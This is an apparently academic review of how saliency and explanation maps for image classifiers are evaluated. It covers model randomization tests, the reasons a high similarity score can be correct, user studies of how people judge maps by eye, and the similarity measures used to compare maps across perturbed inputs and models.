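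Many researchers do not use such tests. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images, found no study that had used a randomization measure. The criticism has had a mixed effect on researchers who do use them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues as its reason for leaving out SSIM, but it reports the rank correlation of absolute maps, to which their proof applies equally. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the same criticism and uses the test only as a complement, but it still interprets lower similarity as stronger dependence on the learned weights. It reports a HOG similarity of 0.19, a rank correlation of 0.42 and an SSIM of 0.35 for the plain gradient. Without a measurement of how much gradient maps vary when the network stays the same, those figures do not show how much of the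 change came from the weights.

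## Why a high score may be correct

A high similarity score should not count against a saliency method when the two networks still have much in common, because a correct map should show what they share. Randomizing the upper layers of a network leaves its trained lower layers unchanged, and Binder and colleagues describe three ways this can keep faithful maps similar.

### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

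The partly randomized network is $S_c(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If a pixel does not affect $\phi(x)$, it cannot affect $S_c(x)$ either. A faithful method should then score that pixel near zero both before and after randomization.

Binder and colleagues illustrate this on VGG-16. They left the layers up to 12 unchanged, randomized those above five times, and made LRP maps for three photographs. The outlines of a fish, fingers and a golf ball stayed visible in the maps, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed faint. These uniform areas were already faint when they explained the sum of the activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve the upper layers.

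The illustration is weaker than the argument. It consists of three images without similarity scores, and it uses an LRP variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Backward passes that favour positive contributions can by themselves lose information about the upper layers, so some of the similarity may come from LRP rather than from $\phi$.

For the gradient, a short calculation shows what this mechanism preserves. By the chain rule, a pixel's score is the sum over the features $\phi_k$ of $v_k\,\partial\phi_k/\partial x_i$, where $v_k$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to feature $k$. Suppose the random layers make the $v_k$ uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Over many random draws, the average squared score is

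$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]=s^2\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial\phi_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Apart from the constant $s^2$, the right-hand side depends only on the trained lower layers. These layers therefore determine which pixels tend to have strong scores, but the sign of each score is random. A faithful gradient map can keep a clearly positive absolute rank correlation after randomization while its signed correlation drops to about zero. Binder and colleagues also consider the test most misleading when researchers run it on absolute maps.

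### Skip connections carry part of the output past a random layer

ResNets consist of blocks that add their input to their output. A skip connection carries the input unchanged around each block's weights, so randomizing the weights does not affect this path.

Binder and colleagues randomized single convolutional layers at four depths of a ResNet-34 and plotted the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after, for the same three photographs. The scores remained clearly correlated. When they randomized the last convolutional layer, the LRP map for the true class hardly changed. LRP can separate the relevance that flows through the skip connection from that which flows through the weights. The skip part stayed almost the same, while the part from the weights changed strongly but was too small to alter the total much.

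They approximate the layers above the block by a linear function, which splits the class score into a part that depends on the random weights $\theta_R$ and a part that does not:

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

If the explanation method is linear, its map splits in the same way, and the map of $B$ is identical before and after randomization. Suppose the map of $B$ has four times the variance of the map of $A$ both times, and the parts are uncorrelated. The two complete maps then have a correlation of 0.8. A method could score lower only by adding noise or by leaving out something that the network still does.

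This argument applies to independent randomization, where the layers above the block keep their trained weights. In a cascade from the output down, the final layer is already random by the time the block is randomized. The skip connection then feeds trained features into a random classifier, which doesn't preserve the original class scores. Binder and colleagues' own comparison of explanation methods used cascades, so fixed class scores can't explain the high SSIM they found there.

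Experimenters sometimes leave other parts of the network trained as well. In its cascade, *Playing the network backward* replaced the weights of the convolutional and linear layers but kept the trained normalization layers. In its vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, it also kept the weights that determine which patches exchange information. Some structure in the transformer's maps may therefore be correct even at what the paper calls full randomization. In the fully randomized ResNet-50, by contrast, the output no longer depended on the image regions that LIME and KernelSHAP switch on and off, so both methods returned constant maps, which the paper counts as a similarity of zero.

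### Strong activations still dominate a random layer

The third mechanism concerns the size of the activations that reach the random layers. We can split the inputs of a unit in the first random layer into a strong set $X_L$ and a weak set $X_S$, so that every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. The unit's weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. How likely is the weak set to contribute more than the strong set?

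The contribution of each set is a sum of activations times random weights, so it is normally distributed around zero. Its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The ratio of two such contributions follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. From this, the 2023 supplement by Binder and colleagues derives a bound. If the strong set's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak set matches or exceeds it is at most

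$$P=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of activations in the sets. With activations five times larger and sets of equal size, $K=5$ and $\gamma=1$. The arctangent of 5 is 1.373, so $P=0.5-0.437$, or about 6 per cent. Random weights therefore seldom reverse the order of the two sets, even though they change the unit's output completely.

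An absolute map also counts large negative contributions. The probability that the weak set is larger in magnitude, regardless of sign, is at most twice as high, or about 13 per cent. The bound also rises when weak activations are more numerous. It is 18 per cent with ten weak activations for each strong one, and 25 per cent with 25, when the two sums have the same spread. However, a viewer sees the brightness of each region, not its total. For the average contribution per activation, $\gamma$ is inverted, and the bound with 25 weak activations for each strong one is only 1.3 per cent.

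Binder and colleagues estimated $K$ and $\gamma$ from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images and found mostly low probabilities. Sparse activations help keep these probabilities low. At least 30 per cent of the activations are zero in most layers of the first two networks, and a zero activation contributes nothing, whatever the weights are.

Extending this result to maps takes several more steps. The theorem covers one unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments for the whole network. It also concerns activations, so a region of the map stands out only if strong activations cluster there. Cao and Wu's boxes suggest that they often cluster on objects. The explanation method must also give larger scores to larger contributions. Binder and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and a variant of LRP do this for positive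 contributions to the same unit.

The plain gradient doesn't multiply by the activations. The derivative of a unit's weighted sum with respect to an input is the weight, whether the activation is 5 or 1. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect lower similarity for the gradient than for LRP even without noise, and this difference would not make either method more faithful. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the activations either. Binder and colleagues consider its maps consistent with their theorem, but Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image explains its high scores more directly.

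### Randomizing from the input upwards

All three mechanisms depend on trained layers below or beside the random ones, so one remedy is to randomize from the input layer upward. Once the first layer is random, every later layer receives scrambled features. Binder and colleagues suggest that this order could suit the test better because it removes the strongly activated features, but they did not try it. Hedström and colleagues did, and found that the order of the layers affects how the test ranks explanation methods. They write that bottom-up randomization still needs empirical validation.

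The ranking of methods is likely to change with the order of randomization, because each order exposes a different defect. Guided backpropagation depends on the early convolutional layers and hardly at all on the last ones, so its maps stay the same for many steps when randomization starts at the output. They can change at the first step when it starts at the input, but by the time it reaches the last layers, the network has no trained features left for those layers to use. Bottom-up randomization is therefore a fairer test of faithful methods, but it can miss a method that ignores the class.

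Both orders end with a completely random network, so comparing only the first and last states avoids having to choose between them, but it cannot show which layers a method responds to. The order sometimes makes little difference. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* reports, for example, that its maps lost their structure at the first step in both directions. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, researchers use both orders as well as single-layer and complete randomization. Two published scores for the same explanation method may therefore come from different tests.

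The same review describes a test in which a high similarity score is correct. The experimenter adds a constant to the inputs and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it, so all later calculations and the output stay the same. Any change in the map is then unwanted. This test complements randomization because a method that returns random numbers fails it.

### Images in which only one object decides the label

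A high score can also be correct because of the images being explained. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and so should the map of a random network that responds to the digit at all, so the two maps can be similar. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld make this point in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and suspect the same is true of ImageNet, where one centred object usually determines the label.

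They describe the problem as confounding. The task influences the map through the model, which learned the task, and also through the image, which comes from the task's data. To isolate the effect of the model, they average over tasks that the same image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E_{S_t}(x)-E_{S'}(x)\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid x)$$

Here $S_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $S'$ is a random one. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case with only the usual task. In one experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a second task to MNIST. They deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's map.

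In their other experiments, they put several objects into one image so that they knew which one a correct map should highlight. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had to identify and looked different from the maps of a random network.

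The test for photographs used pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the picture from the first group, which appeared on a random side. A pretrained ResNet18, fine-tuned on these pairs to about 77 per cent accuracy, was compared with the same network before fine-tuning and with a random one. For an espresso beside a baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the other two networks' maps highlighted both pictures. This held for the plain gradient and for guided backpropagation, so both methods passed.

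Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye and did not report similarity scores. Even with an ideal result, the scores would not be zero. Suppose each object fills a quarter of the image, the random network's map marks both objects evenly, and the fine-tuned network's map marks only one. The rank correlation between the maps is then 0.58. If the image had a single object and both maps marked it, the correlation would be 1.

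The experiments show that the earlier failure of guided backpropagation depended partly on the task, but not that the method explains the network's choice of class. Fine-tuning may have made the lower layers respond less to baboons and payphones, and guided backpropagation would reflect that even if the last layers had no effect on its maps. Randomizing only the last layer of the fine-tuned network would have distinguished between these possibilities. Chaszczewicz concludes that a failed test doesn't show that a method is generally insensitive to the weights, because the result depends on the method, the model and the task together. That is a fair reading of the failures on MNIST, but a map that stays identical when only the last layer of VGG-16 changes still counts against the method.

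The averaged criterion is also easy to satisfy. A method passes if its maps differ on one suitable task, and the researcher chooses the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld themselves warn that it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

### The multiplier and the choice of measure

Multiplying by the input can also produce similarity that is partly correct. Integrated gradients correctly gives a pixel that equals the baseline a score of zero in every network, because the pixel did not change and so contributed nothing to the change in the class score. The high scores of bright pixels under random weights have no such justification, and a user could mistake them for something the network learned.

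Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplier, and also made maps on Inception with eight methods, all without it. The maps from DeepLIFT and from the methods that use unmodified gradients changed under randomization. On MNIST with shuffled labels, integrated gradients showed the digit when the multiplier was included and almost no structure when it was left out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users look at both versions. Their evidence comes mainly from one image, with a check on ten.

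The results would support different conclusions depending on which measure was reported alone. On Inception, the multiplier makes a large difference when measured by SSIM but none when measured by Spearman correlation. The comparison for the text model relies mainly on cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two lists of scores divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths.

Cosine similarity gives the largest scores the most influence. If one network gives five words the scores 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the cosine similarity is 0.92 because both networks rely mostly on the first word. The rank correlation is zero because the order of the other four words is reversed. If the question is which word decided the classification, 0.92 is more informative. But cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so the absolute values of two unrelated maps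 of Gaussian noise would score about 0.64.

Rank correlations are also harder to interpret for short texts. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that rank correlations varied more for text than for images. One of their examples has six words and a start marker, and the rank correlation between two unrelated lists of seven scores has a standard deviation of 0.41. A value of 0.4 for a single sentence could therefore easily arise by chance, and only the average over many sentences is very informative.

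They also calculated infidelity, the average squared error when the map is used to predict how a change to the input changes the output. For integrated gradients with the multiplier, they changed the input by the whole difference between the image and the baseline. On Inception, this error fell from 2.8 to 0.06 after they randomized the last layer, then rose to more than 12 million two steps later. They attribute the rise to a less smooth network and noisier gradients. But squared error also grows with the square of the output's scale, which random weights can change enormously, so the fall to 0.06 surely doesn't mean that the map became forty times better.

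### A yes-or-no test or a ranking

None of these critics rejects the idea behind the model randomization test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the network's predictions and, through them, the explanation. Two surveys, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), treat sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient.

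The dispute is about using the size of the score to rank methods. Binder and colleagues write that the score "should only be used as a binary test" for whether randomization had any effect. In their 2022 version, they objected to using it to choose between two methods that both pass. In the 2023 version, they objected to using it to discriminate between methods at all, which goes too far if one method fails.

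Ranking by similarity assumes that the best possible score is zero. If the sky still has no effect on the randomized network's output, or a skip connection still passes on most of the old class score, the correct score is above zero. The correct score also differs between methods, since a gradient map and an LRP map measure different things. A method with an SSIM of 0.2 may therefore be no better than one with 0.4, and could be worse if a faithful map should score 0.4.

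A yes-or-no test has the opposite weakness, because almost everything passes. Hedström and colleagues report that all the methods they tested changed to some degree. The gradient is an exact calculation, so even a tiny difference between two maps must come from the weights, and a strict reading would count it as a pass. The test is harder to pass if researchers also measure how far the class scores changed. When a ResNet's scores before and after randomization are strongly correlated, a similar map is not a concern. When the last layer is random and the class scores are unrelated to the old ones, an unchanged map is a failure that none of the three mechanisms can justify. Guided backpropagation on VGG-16 fails in this sense, even though it passes on the paired photographs.

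Binder and colleagues suggest two refinements that would make the size of the score more meaningful. Researchers could compare only pixels to which the trained lower layers respond, much as Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels of MNIST, and could exclude whatever passes through skip connections. Both require a separate analysis for each architecture, so researchers could no longer apply the test unchanged to every network.

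## Studies of people who judge explanation maps by eye

Similarity measures compare arrays of scores, but a person inspecting an explanation sees a picture drawn from those scores. The picture omits some of the information in the array, so two explanations can differ in ways that no viewer could notice.

### How scores become a picture

Display software typically drops the signs of the scores, caps the highest ones at a percentile, divides by the remaining maximum and converts the results to colours. It often overlays the coloured map on the photograph. The table shows six pixels at each of these steps for a trained and a randomized network. The cap is each map's second-highest magnitude, which stands in for the 99th percentile of a full-size map.

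| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, trained network | 40 | −8 | 4 | −2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Score, randomized network | −0.08 | 0.3 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Capped magnitude, trained network | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Capped magnitude, randomized network | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Brightness on screen, both networks | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

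The two pictures are identical, even though four of the five nonzero pixels have changed sign, the scores are about a hundred times smaller, and a different pixel is the strongest. The signed rank correlation between the original maps is −0.94, and the absolute rank correlation is 0.94.

Diverging colours would have shown the changes of sign, but many displays have no colour for a negative score. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, draw their maps in grey or from white to red to avoid clutter. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the overlay runs from black for no contribution to white for the strongest, so it can't mark evidence as counting against a finding.

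The colour scale also affects which of the remaining differences a viewer notices. Xia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, discuss three ways to draw eye-fixation maps, which show where people look in a photograph. In plain grey, small values are invisible. The rainbow scale jet makes them visible, but the distance between two of its colours may not match how different they look. Histogram equalization spreads the scores evenly over the grey levels, which in effect replaces each score with its rank. A viewer of two equalized absolute maps therefore sees the same ranks that absolute rank correlation compares, including those in the faint background.

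An overlay adds something that both pictures share. If the map has a weight of $\alpha$ in the blend and the photograph $1-\alpha$, and both have equal contrast, the correlation between the displayed pictures of two unrelated maps is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}$$

This is 0.5 for an even blend and 0.69 for a weight of 0.4. Viewers can partly separate the layers by colour, but the photograph still supplies most of the sharp detail.

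### Would you sell this model?

The best-known test of how people judge explanation maps by eye is a 2020 user study by Adebayo and colleagues. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and an explanation map. They rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

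The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, which the researchers chose partly because these methods had done comparatively well in randomization tests. The classifier was a ResNet-50 for ten breeds, in five conditions:

- a normal model
- a model with a random last layer
- a model trained on random labels
- a model trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas
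- the normal model applied to breeds it had never seen

Participants clearly rejected the models with a random last layer or random labels, and they did not recommend the model for unfamiliar breeds. They nearly always gave the wrong breed predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. Anyone who knows the breeds can identify such a model from its wrong predictions, so these ratings don't show whether people could have detected it from the maps alone. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the labels in a task they have no expertise in.

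The model that had learned the backgrounds is the more informative case, because the researchers tested it on pictures with the same backgrounds, where its labels would mostly have been right. The table gives the median rating, with the mean in brackets.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

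Participants who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal one, and most said that the map did not highlight the part they expected. Some still recommended the faulty model. Participants who saw integrated gradients maps rated it slightly higher than the normal one. The artificial backgrounds may have looked suspicious, but they can't fully explain the lower ratings, since they did not lower ratings among those who saw integrated gradients maps.

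The study had no group that saw only the predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included one in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal and did not tell the other. SmoothGrad was the only method tested that produces explanation maps.

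Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone, a statistically significant difference. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the maps made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject the model. Participants who had been warned gave the same median ratings, but the difference in their group was not significant. They rejected the model only when shown TCAV (median 2), which scores how much a named concept matters to a class instead of drawing a map.

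### Explanations that have nothing to do with the model

A stricter test is to show people an explanation that can't be right and check whether they notice. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports such an experiment with a classifier deliberately biased on pictures of huskies and wolves. Participants studied examples of its decisions and then tried to predict its decisions. One group saw explanation maps with the examples, another saw none, and a control group saw maps of what stands out in the photograph, computed without using the classifier.

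The control group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than the group without maps. This suggests that its members believed the maps, since they could have done as well as the other group by ignoring them. The control maps resemble those of an explanation method that responds only to the image, so this result is the closest evidence on how people treat a destroyed explanation.

Two experiments test other kinds of explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people judged the size of a model's error, some with a written explanation. They were right 48 per cent of the time with the correct text, 46 per cent with a text written for a different case and 45 per cent with no text. Average confidence was slightly higher with either text than without. *ProDG* (2026) explains a class through pictures of typical features. Participants were asked whether an explanation based on the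 model's most strongly activated classes or one based on random classes better matched a photograph. They did better than chance on ImageNet, but a person can answer this question by looking for pictures that resemble the photograph, without learning anything about the model.

### Reading a map with the answer in mind

People tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). Explanation maps encourage this because they highlight part of an image but leave viewers to work out why. For the normal model in the 2020 study, 30 per cent of participants with gradient maps and 40 per cent with SmoothGrad maps gave as a reason that the map highlighted the part they expected. These participants were comparing the map with their own idea of a dog, which a guided backpropagation map of an untrained network could match equally well.

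Experts also read their expectations into maps, and their expectations are more detailed. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a specialist looked at a map for a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, and thought it helped to emphasize the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign. The map marked the eye region but could not show whether the model had used the slant, the distance between the eyes or something else there. The model's diagnosis was right, and doctors who saw the map improved more than those who saw only the prediction, so a reading that goes beyond the evidence can still help. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reported being more confident with heatmaps "because I can see what it saw". The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning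 for Cancer Imaging* calls this an "illusion of interpretability" and describes the risk as greatest when a map agrees with clinical intuition.

The order in which a study presents information can reduce this bias or build it in. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people the photograph and the correct label, then asked which heatmap gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". The participants were not told what the model had used, so they could judge accuracy only by their own expectations. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people to name the class from the heatmap before it revealed the answer. Every image contained at least two objects, so a map that outlined everything would not have helped them. Withholding the answer removes the influence of the label, but the task still tests whether a map points clearly at the intended class, not whether it is faithful.

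Ratings of trust have no correct answer. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps made them trust a classification. A convincing map of a bad model could also make people trust it. Medical research relies heavily on such ratings. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies with clinicians. Of the 33 that measured trust explicitly, 24 reported an increase. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit and two found harm. Some studies found that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

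### Do the measures agree with people?

Researchers often use SSIM in place of human judgments of how similar two maps look. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) describes it as a measure of perceptual similarity between heatmaps, while *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) calls it problematic for that purpose and reports it only for reference. To test whether SSIM matches human judgment, researchers would have to show people three maps, ask which of the first two looks more like the third, and check how often each similarity measure gives the same answer.

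Researchers have run studies of this kind on eye-fixation maps. Li and others published the first in 2015, with 22 participants and maps shown in the jet colour scale. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), they ranked fixation models by these judgments and compared that ranking with the rankings produced by nine measures. Xia and colleagues later repeated the experiment, showing equalized grey maps beside the original photograph. Sixteen people each answered 8,400 questions on 400 images, choosing which of two predicted maps was more similar to the map of actual fixations.

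In 79.5 per cent of the questions, at least 10 of the 16 people chose the same map, but random choices would produce that much agreement in 45 per cent of questions. Xia and colleagues then tested ten measures, giving more weight to questions on which people agreed. The best measure, a version of the area under the ROC curve that corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre, matched the viewers' choices 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a subset of 50 images, Pearson correlation reached 55.9 per cent. A neural network trained on the viewers' answers for other images reached 88.8 per cent.

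The choice of maps may explain part of the winning measure's lead. One of the seven predictions for each image was the average fixation map of the datasets, and this map appeared in 6 of every 21 pairs. Viewers usually rejected it, and a measure that corrects for central bias also ranks it low. The sample was also narrow, with 15 men and one woman, all aged 21 to 24.

The participants' reasons are relevant to explanation maps too. They looked mainly at whether the strongest and weakest regions overlapped, then at how compact the regions were, how clean the background was, and the number and shape of the regions. Rank correlation counts every pixel equally, so it can be low even when two maps have the same strongest regions. These viewers would probably have called such maps similar.

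The ten measures did not include Spearman correlation, SSIM or HOG similarity, and no study of this kind appears to have been published for explanation maps. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2018 that quantifying human visual perception was still an open research question. A suitable experiment would show participants a trained network's map beside two others, one from the same network for a slightly altered image and one from a network with a random last layer. Without seeing any predictions, participants would say which of the two is closer to the first map, once with absolute and once with diverging colours. Their answers would show how often people detect the random network and which measure best predicts their choices.

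Researchers have used rules of thumb in the meantime. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) treated an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justified these ranges with the scores of unrelated pictures, which were below 0.00023 for Gaussian noise and below 0.005 for natural images. Those scores establish the low end of the scale, but not the point at which people begin to see two maps as similar.

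The 2020 paper likewise uses SSIM for visual similarity and Spearman correlation for similarity of ranking. It compared gradient maps of Fashion MNIST pictures from two networks, one trained on Fashion MNIST and the other on handwritten digits. The SSIM was 0.70 and the rank correlation was 0.001. Adebayo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps look alike but rank the pixels differently. Their example pictures support that, but no participant rated them, and SSIM can also be high just because both maps are faint.

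### Why agreement with viewers can be a fault

A measure that predicted viewers' judgments perfectly would give the six-pixel maps of the trained and randomized networks a score of 1, because the two maps produce the same picture. Like the viewers, it would therefore fail to detect the reversed signs and the hundredfold drop in magnitude.

SSIM has this limitation when researchers calculate it on the displayed pictures, where it is exactly 1 for those maps. On the signed maps, each divided by its largest magnitude, SSIM is about −0.6 if the six pixels form one window. This value reflects the changes of sign but not the drop in size, which the scaling removes. Comparisons with human gaze have the same limitation by design. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) converts explanation maps and gaze maps into non-negative scores that add up to one, so neither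 the sign nor the total of an explanation can affect the result.

A measure used to assess how maps are displayed should agree with viewers. A developer checking whether a new colour scale or a compressed image file would change what a doctor sees should ignore differences that no doctor could see. A researcher testing whether randomization destroyed an explanation needs those differences, and should compare the signed scores before any display step and report the size of both maps.

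## Comparing maps across attacked inputs, compressed models and medical images

A high similarity score counts against an explanation method in a randomization test, but it is the desired result in many applied comparisons. An engineer who compresses a network to fit on a phone hopes that its explanations stay the same, and so does a hospital that retrains a network on newer scans. *SAM* (2020) keeps the image and the network fixed and changes only the explanation method's settings, using similarity measures that follow Adebayo and colleagues.

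In a stability test, a high similarity score is the good result, so the methods that can do well without explaining anything differ from those in a randomization test. Random noise does well in a randomization test but fails any stability test. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, so it is perfectly stable when only the network changes and therefore fails the randomization test. A stability score means little for a method that has not also responded to randomization.

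### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues looked for tiny changes to an image that alter its explanation map but not the predicted class. They compared the maps by rank correlation and by the overlap of their highest-scoring pixels. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reprints some of their examples. In these, an invisible change to the image leaves the predicted class the same but moves the highlights to features that a person would not consider relevant.

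In a simple network, the change to the input that most disturbs the map is also the one that most disturbs the prediction. In deep networks, the two changes have different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and describe them as orthogonal. An attacker can therefore change the map a great deal while the class score hardly moves. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that explanation maps are meaningless, and a low similarity score would not prove it, because the gradient at the attacked image may be just as exact as the gradient at the original.

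#### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap ignores the background and compares only the $k$ pixels with the highest scores or magnitudes. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are these sets of pixels in two maps, there are two common versions:

$$t=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{|T_A\cup T_B|}=\frac{t}{2-t}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose six pixels score 9, 7, −5, 2, 1 and 0 in one map and 8, 1, 6, 7, 0 and 2 in the other. By magnitude, the top three are pixels 1, 2 and 3 in the first map and pixels 1, 3 and 4 in the second. These sets share two pixels, so $t=0.67$ and the IoU is 0.5. For unrelated maps, $t$ is on average the fraction of pixels selected, so selecting the top 20 per cent gives $t=0.2$ and an IoU of about 0.11.

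Pixel 3 counts as a match here even though its sign differs. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) uses stricter versions to compare two models. Sign agreement counts only shared top features with the same sign, which lowers the score in the example to 0.33. Signed-set agreement is 1 if both top sets contain the same features with the same signs, and 0 otherwise.

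Another common measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of pixels and checks whether both maps put them in the same order. By magnitude, the example has 10 pairs in the same order and 5 in the opposite order. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, subtract the second number from the first and divide by all 15 pairs, which gives 0.33. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines the measure as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which is 0.67. Unrelated maps score 0 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, so a paper has to state which one it uses. (The formula printed in the 2024 paper omits half of the agreeing pairs on average, so even identical maps would score only about 0.5.)

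#### Shifts of a few pixels

Rank correlation and top-k overlap compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. If the top 100 pixels form a 10 × 10 block, shifting them one pixel to the side gives an overlap of 0.9, but the same shift gives an overlap of zero if the pixels are isolated. A low score for an attacked image may therefore reflect a tiny shift in a speckled map, even though both maps mark the same object.

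One remedy is to count a top pixel as matched if the other map has a top pixel anywhere in the 3 × 3 square around it. Both examples then score 1. But this tolerance also raises the score of unrelated maps. If each map's top 20 per cent of pixels are scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one top pixel among nine is $1-0.8^9$, or 0.87. With the top 1 per cent, it is 0.09. A measure that tolerates shifts therefore needs a small $k$, or at least a reference value for the chosen $k$ and tolerance.

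#### Is the map unstable, or the network?

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to basing these tests on adversarial attacks, because the result then depends on how well the network itself resists attack. It instead compares inputs that the network treats as similar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) raises a related doubt about sensitivity, which measures how far a map can move when the input changes slightly. This measure is based on the assumption that a slight change has little effect on the prediction, which is false for adversarial images. The paper's own robustness scores correlate only weakly with sensitivity, so a method can be stable by one definition but not the other.

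Random noise is a milder change than an attack. Mikriukov and colleagues added increasing amounts of it to 100 pictures of tomato leaves and compared the maps before and after. They used SSIM for the pictures because images are spatial, and rank correlations for data tables, where features have no neighbours. As the noise grew, average SSIM fell and the network's uncertainty rose, with a rank correlation of −1.0 between the two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares averages at only seven noise levels, and any two quantities that steadily move in opposite directions would produce the same figure. Their experiments on data tables give better evidence because they also compared individual cases, and explanations were clearly less stable where the model was uncertain.

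### Pearson correlation on raw scores

Pearson correlation on raw scores leaves out the ranking step of Spearman's measure, so large scores have more influence than small ones. Take two maps that agree on which 5 per cent of pixels are strongest, with random differences everywhere else. Let the strong group's average lie $D$ standard deviations above the background, where the standard deviation is that of the scores within each group. With a fraction $p$ of the pixels in the strong group, the correlation is

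$$r=\frac{p(1-p)D^2}{p(1-p)D^2+1}$$

For $p=0.05$ and $D=10$, this is 0.83. The Spearman correlation of the same maps is 0.14, while their top-5-per-cent overlap is 1. Pearson correlation is the better choice if the strong pixels matter most, but a few extreme pixels can dominate it. If two unrelated maps of 224 × 224 pixels share ten pixels that score 100 standard deviations above the rest, their Pearson correlation rises from 0 to 0.67.

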